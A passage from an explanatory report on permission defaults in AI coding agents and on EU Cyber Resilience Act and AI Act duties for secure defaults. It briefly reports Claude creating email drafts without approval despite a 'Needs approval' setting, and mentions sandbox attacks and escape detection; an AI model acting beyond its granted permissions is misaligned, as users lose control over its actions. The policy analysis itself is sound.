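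In a press release on 4 February, UpGuard described this as "one in five developers" giving agents unrestricted access. The original data don't support that, because UpGuard counted files, and one developer can have a file for each of several projects. Developers normally keep these files private, so those who published them may be less careful than most. People who never saved a rule may not have such a file. "Unrestricted" is also too strong, since permission to delete files isn't permission to do everything. Only 2.6% of the files let Claude open a shell and run any command.

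Anthropic's data on users are no more reassuring. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that amount to nearly the same thing. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with such broad rules could be about 48% or about 24%. Auto mode ignores these rules while it is on.

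### Boundaries in place of prompts

A sandbox reduces the number of permission requests without relying on anyone's judgement of each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, reports that sandboxing cut requests by 84% in the company's internal use. The agent can work freely inside the project folder and connect to approved websites, and it asks only when it needs something beyond those limits. At launch, users had to turn the sandbox on themselves.

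The 84% figure measures interruptions rather than safety. The remaining 16 requests in every 100 should be more worth reading because each involves crossing a boundary, but Anthropic doesn't report whether people read them more carefully. The tests by Pirch and colleagues are better evidence that boundaries prevent harm. In those tests, Nanobot with its sandbox on withstood all the sandbox-related attacks that worked on OpenClaw.

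Boundaries matter even more for users who can't judge what a command will do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that a developer can usually predict a delete command's effect, but an office worker shouldn't have to. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has shared. The user still has to choose those folders sensibly, because the virtual machine won't stop the agent from deleting files in a folder shared with permission to delete.

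Automated review and a sandbox can also work together, since each can catch some mistakes that the other misses. If the reviewing model wrongly approved a deletion outside the project, the sandbox would stop it. The reviewing model might also stop a harmful deletion inside the project, which the sandbox permits. At launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in an isolated environment, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

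Users can switch off the default, whatever it is. In Anthropic's August figures, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at least once started a session this way or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands. Experienced users let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it had adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

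These figures show that many people switch the protection off, but not how many would have kept a milder default. Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on 14 August 2026, so it could investigate this by comparing people who first installed Claude Code just before that date with those who installed it just after. It could check whether the later group was less likely to be bypassing the checks a month after installing.

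## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the duty to ship secure defaults

Anthropic and OpenClaw's developers chose their own default settings and could change them whenever they liked. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require companies that sell software in the EU to deliver it with safe default settings. The act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

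### What counts as a secure default

The Act applies when someone supplies a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This can include free products, such as an app that a company gives away to sell other services through it. Medical devices, cars and some other products have their own rules and are exempt.

The Act requires manufacturers to deliver each product "with a secure by default configuration" and let the user reset it to its original state. It doesn't define a secure configuration. Each manufacturer has to assess the product's risks and document how it has applied this and the other requirements, such as controlling access and limiting the ways an attacker could get in. Official technical standards will eventually give more detail, but *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a review for French open-source developers, reports that the EU had not published any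 by September.

The Act also bars products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and its definition of a vulnerability includes any susceptibility that an attacker can exploit. Read literally, that could cover prompt injection. This is unlikely to ban agents, because manufacturers apply the requirement based on their risk assessment. However, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of official guidance, explains that a manufacturer can't excuse a risk by citing costs or its own risk tolerance. If no other measure is enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or functions. An agent that reads email would then probably need a sandbox or some other limit on what a malicious email can make it do.

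Manufacturers can agree to a less secure default only for a product tailor-made for a particular business customer who explicitly accepts different terms. A bank could order an agent that starts with full command access on isolated machines. A consumer can't waive the protection, and a business that buys a standard product apparently can't either.

Users can change the settings after delivery, but the manufacturer must warn them about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks bypassed, so the maker of a coding agent would struggle to argue that it could not foresee users doing this.

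### Dates and amendments

| Date | What starts or is due |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on approving the organisations that will assess higher-risk products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All other duties, including secure defaults |
| 11 December 2030 | The European Commission's first evaluation of the Act |

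Stanislavova's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that these dates were unchanged in early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* also confirmed the reporting date and the 2027 date when it announced the guidance in July. The guidance isn't legally binding.

The Cyber Resilience Act may still be amended. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would let companies report an incident once instead of separately under several laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the Act among the laws affected. The Council of the European Union (2026), which represents national governments, was still negotiating the cybersecurity provisions in June 2026.

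A product on the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it later, for example by adding a feature that raises the security risk. Orrick reports that even then, the manufacturer doesn't have to make the whole product comply. An unsafe default could therefore remain if the modification doesn't affect it.

### Updates and reports

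Manufacturers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter. Where automatic updates are appropriate, they must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off. The argument for auditing depends on users installing the fixes, which automatic updates make more likely. The requirement might not have helped much with PHP, because it doesn't cover components meant to be built into other products, or products for professional networks where users wouldn't expect automatic updates.

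Since September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to report it to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the vulnerability, the attack and any measures users can take.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, it sends a final report.

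A severe incident has the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the second notification. Malicious code in a product's release channel, as in the LiteLLM attack, would be a severe incident. A flaw that researchers find in good faith doesn't have to be reported unless an attacker has used it.

Manufacturers also have to tell affected users. A collection of reports on unfixed flaws would be useful to attackers, so in exceptional cases a national team can delay sharing a report with other countries.

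### Three kinds of AI product

A company that sells a desktop agent for €10 a month is the agent's manufacturer and has all the duties above. If the agent depends on a model that the company runs on its own servers, that service counts as part of the product. A model that another company develops and runs independently would normally not be part of the product, though the manufacturer should still consider the risks of relying on it.

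A control page open to the internet without a password, like Mage AI's old default, would almost certainly violate the Act. It's less clear whether an agent may run commands without approval by default. The manufacturer could argue that running commands is the agent's purpose, while a regulator could point to the duties to limit attack surfaces and reduce the impact of an incident.

The Act mostly doesn't apply to a free agent maintained by volunteers. Volunteers who publish the code and make no money from it aren't supplying it commercially, so they have no duty to choose safe defaults. According to Orrick, a donation link doesn't change this, even if donations exceed the project's costs, unless donating is in effect the price of access. People who only contribute code to someone else's project are also exempt. The Act therefore gives little direct protection to users of a free agent like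 OpenClaw.

A model that people can use only through a website is usually outside the Act as well, because they don't install or run the software themselves, though other EU cybersecurity rules apply to larger cloud companies. But if the model's provider also offers a phone app that needs the model to work, the Act covers the model service to the extent that the app depends on it. The Act could therefore cover the permission settings of an assistant offered as an app but not those of a nearly identical assistant that runs in a browser.

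### Stewards and sellers of free code

The Act sets lighter rules for open-source stewards. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. The foundation that OpenClaw has been moving to might qualify as a steward.

A steward must:

- have a documented policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities
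- cooperate with regulators who ask for help in reducing a risk
- report exploited vulnerabilities, to the extent that it takes part in development
- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides to developers.

Stewards can't be fined for any breach, and they don't have to ensure that the software has secure defaults.

A company that sells a product built on free code is responsible for that product. It must check that the free components don't make the product insecure, for example by looking at their update history and known vulnerabilities. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must fix the flaw in its own product, tell the component's maintainers, and share any fix it writes. The maintainers don't become liable just because someone else sells their work. A company that sold a packaged version of the volunteers' agent would therefore have to give it secure defaults, even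 though the volunteers didn't.

It was long unclear how the Act treats the many companies that sell one edition of a program and give away another. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Addressing your questions about the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported in February that people were still unsure about the steward's role. Fermigier points out that the English text defines a steward as an organisation "other than a manufacturer", while the French means other than *the* manufacturer of the product in question. The July guidance lets a company be both the manufacturer of its paid edition and the steward of its free one.

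This arrangement makes it easier for companies to keep publishing free editions. But it also lets a company give paying customers secure defaults and leave them out of an almost identical free edition. The Commission could revise the guidance, and a court wouldn't have to follow it.

### Open-source systems and models under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, regulates AI systems according to their use and has separate duties for general-purpose models. It exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk (such as those that screen job applicants), are put to prohibited uses, or have transparency duties (such as chatbots that must make clear they are AI).

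The AI Act exempts developers of general-purpose models from some duties if they license the model for anyone to use, change and share, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

| Duty of the developer | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
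|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Lifted | Remains |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Lifted | Remains |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Lifted | Remains |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Remains | Remains |
| A public summary of the training content | Remains | Remains |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | Doesn't apply | Applies |

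The AI Act requires less openness than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because developers don't have to publish their training code or enough information to build an equivalent model. Lawmakers intended the Act's open-source exemptions for models that developers don't monetise.

A high-risk AI system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its manufacturer declares that it reaches the necessary level of protection.

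The European Parliament adopted a separate Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that it mainly gave the EU more time.

### Whether openness can replace documentation

The AI Act's exemptions rest on the idea that published weights and basic information already make a model transparent. A company that wants to build an email agent can download the model and test it, so requiring formal documentation might create work with little benefit. Large developers can do that work more easily than a university group, which might decide not to publish its model.

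But the company can't learn from the weights and code how the developer selected the data, which dangerous behaviour it tested for, or which uses it considers unsafe. The company can run its own tests, but then every company that uses the model has to repeat work the developer could have done once. CISA and its partners make the same complaint about hardening guides. Open-1B's developers published enough to answer many questions about its training, but most open-weight developers publish much less.

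Lawmakers partly accepted this objection. They acknowledged in the AI Act's recitals that releasing a model doesn't necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright, so they kept the duties covering both.

Under Article 32(5) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer of certain higher-risk open-source products can assess the product itself instead of using an outside assessor, but only if it publishes the technical documentation. This seems better for auditors than waiving the documentation because the code is open, since they can compare the manufacturer's stated design with its code.

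### Regulating what an agent shows its user

Neither Act prescribes what an agent's permission screen should look like. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, proposed regulating such interfaces directly. They examined 22 agent systems and found six design patterns that a law could require:

- The user can see the agent's reasoning, plans and actions.
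- The user can interrupt the agent or take over the task.
- On sensitive pages, such as a bank's website, the agent works only under the user's direct supervision and collects less information.
- The user can set rules, including when the agent must ask for approval.
- The user can inspect and edit what the agent remembers.
- If the agent has low-level control of a computer, the screen shows that it is in a sandbox and whether the sandbox is still working.

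Rules like these have precedents. Several countries require marketing emails to have an unsubscribe button, accessibility laws require interfaces that disabled people can use, and privacy laws require consent and opt-out controls.

Feng and colleagues argue that a visible control forces developers to build the mechanism it depends on. A working stop button, for example, requires an agent that can halt safely partway through a task, and perhaps undo its last step. To display a sandbox's status, a developer needs a way to detect escapes from it. Few developers show this information now, so Feng and colleagues would regulate it before features that developers already have a commercial reason to offer.

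A control shown on screen can also fail to do what it appears to do. Michael and Roesner found that Claude created email drafts without asking even when the tool was set to "Needs approval". Regulators would therefore have to test behaviour as well as inspect screens, and Feng and colleagues recommend preparing outside evaluators to do so. They also concede that an agent's displayed reasoning may not match what drives its actions, and that people told to watch an agent may stop paying attention.

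Some of the patterns may not protect users much even if they work as intended. In Yan's experiment, the people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Feng and colleagues call for testing the effects on users. This should happen before a pattern becomes law, because a detailed rule could preserve a poor design. A law requiring human approval for every command, for example, would have prevented Anthropic from replacing those requests with auto mode, which caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did.

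### Lessons from bans on default passwords

Laws against default passwords are an older and simpler form of the same duty. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to either come with a unique password or make the user change the password at first use. Since April 2024, the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure regime has required passwords on consumer devices to be unique to each device or chosen by the user.

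The case for these laws rests mostly on how past attacks worked. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices by trying about 60 common factory usernames and passwords. Devices with unique random passwords would have resisted that method. This is good evidence that such passwords protect a device, but it doesn't show how many manufacturers obey the law or whether attackers switch to exploiting software flaws.

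Measuring a ban's effect is hard because the ban applies to all new devices from one date and leaves old ones in use. If owners replace a tenth of their devices each year, only about a fifth of devices will be new two years after a ban. Even a perfect ban would then have reduced takeovers by at most about a fifth, assuming old and new devices were equally attractive targets. Comparing countries can also understate the benefit, because a manufacturer may change its passwords worldwide to comply with one country's law.

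A better study would compare the same product models made just before and just after the deadline, checking how many accept a known password and how many are taken over by attackers. Google's and Microsoft's figures on sign-in checks show that changing a default can do a lot of good, but those companies acted voluntarily, and a manufacturer that acts only to avoid a fine may do the minimum.

A password rule can set a very low minimum. If the UK's basic rule applied to software like OpenClaw, a user-chosen password of "a", which OpenClaw's gateway once accepted, could satisfy it. A password rule also may not cover a product that has no password. The Cyber Resilience Act's broader wording covers both problems, but manufacturers and regulators will find it harder to tell what complies.

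### Costs for small developers and open-source projects

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2022, it estimated total compliance costs of up to €29 billion, about 2% of the affected companies' turnover. It expected fewer security incidents to save €180 billion to €290 billion a year. These are forecasts, and the 2% average is a poor guide to costs at small companies, which have to spread the fixed costs of a risk assessment and documentation over fewer sales. The German press release *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (November 2026) calls for slimming down the Act to relieve medium-sized firms.

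The Commission replies that it has made compliance easier. Its guidance includes 67 practical examples and pays particular attention to small firms. Most manufacturers can assess their own products. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, though they still have to report. Fermigier notes that the reporting platform opened without a way to submit reports automatically, so staff have to fill in about 20 fields by hand.

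In 2022, open-source developers feared that the Act would threaten all free software. Fermigier thinks the final text and the guidance largely spare individual contributors and projects that make no money, but don't settle who pays maintainers. If a thousand manufacturers use the same free library, each has to check it, and many may send the same questions to the same few volunteers. The volunteers have no duty to answer, but those on a popular project could still spend a lot of time on such requests.

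Article 25 of the Act allows the Commission to set up a voluntary security attestation scheme. An open-source project could obtain an attestation once and show it to every manufacturer, and manufacturers could pay for the assessment. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026), published by the Eclipse Foundation, presents the scheme as a way to reduce the compliance burden and give projects long-term funding. The scheme did not exist as of September 2026.
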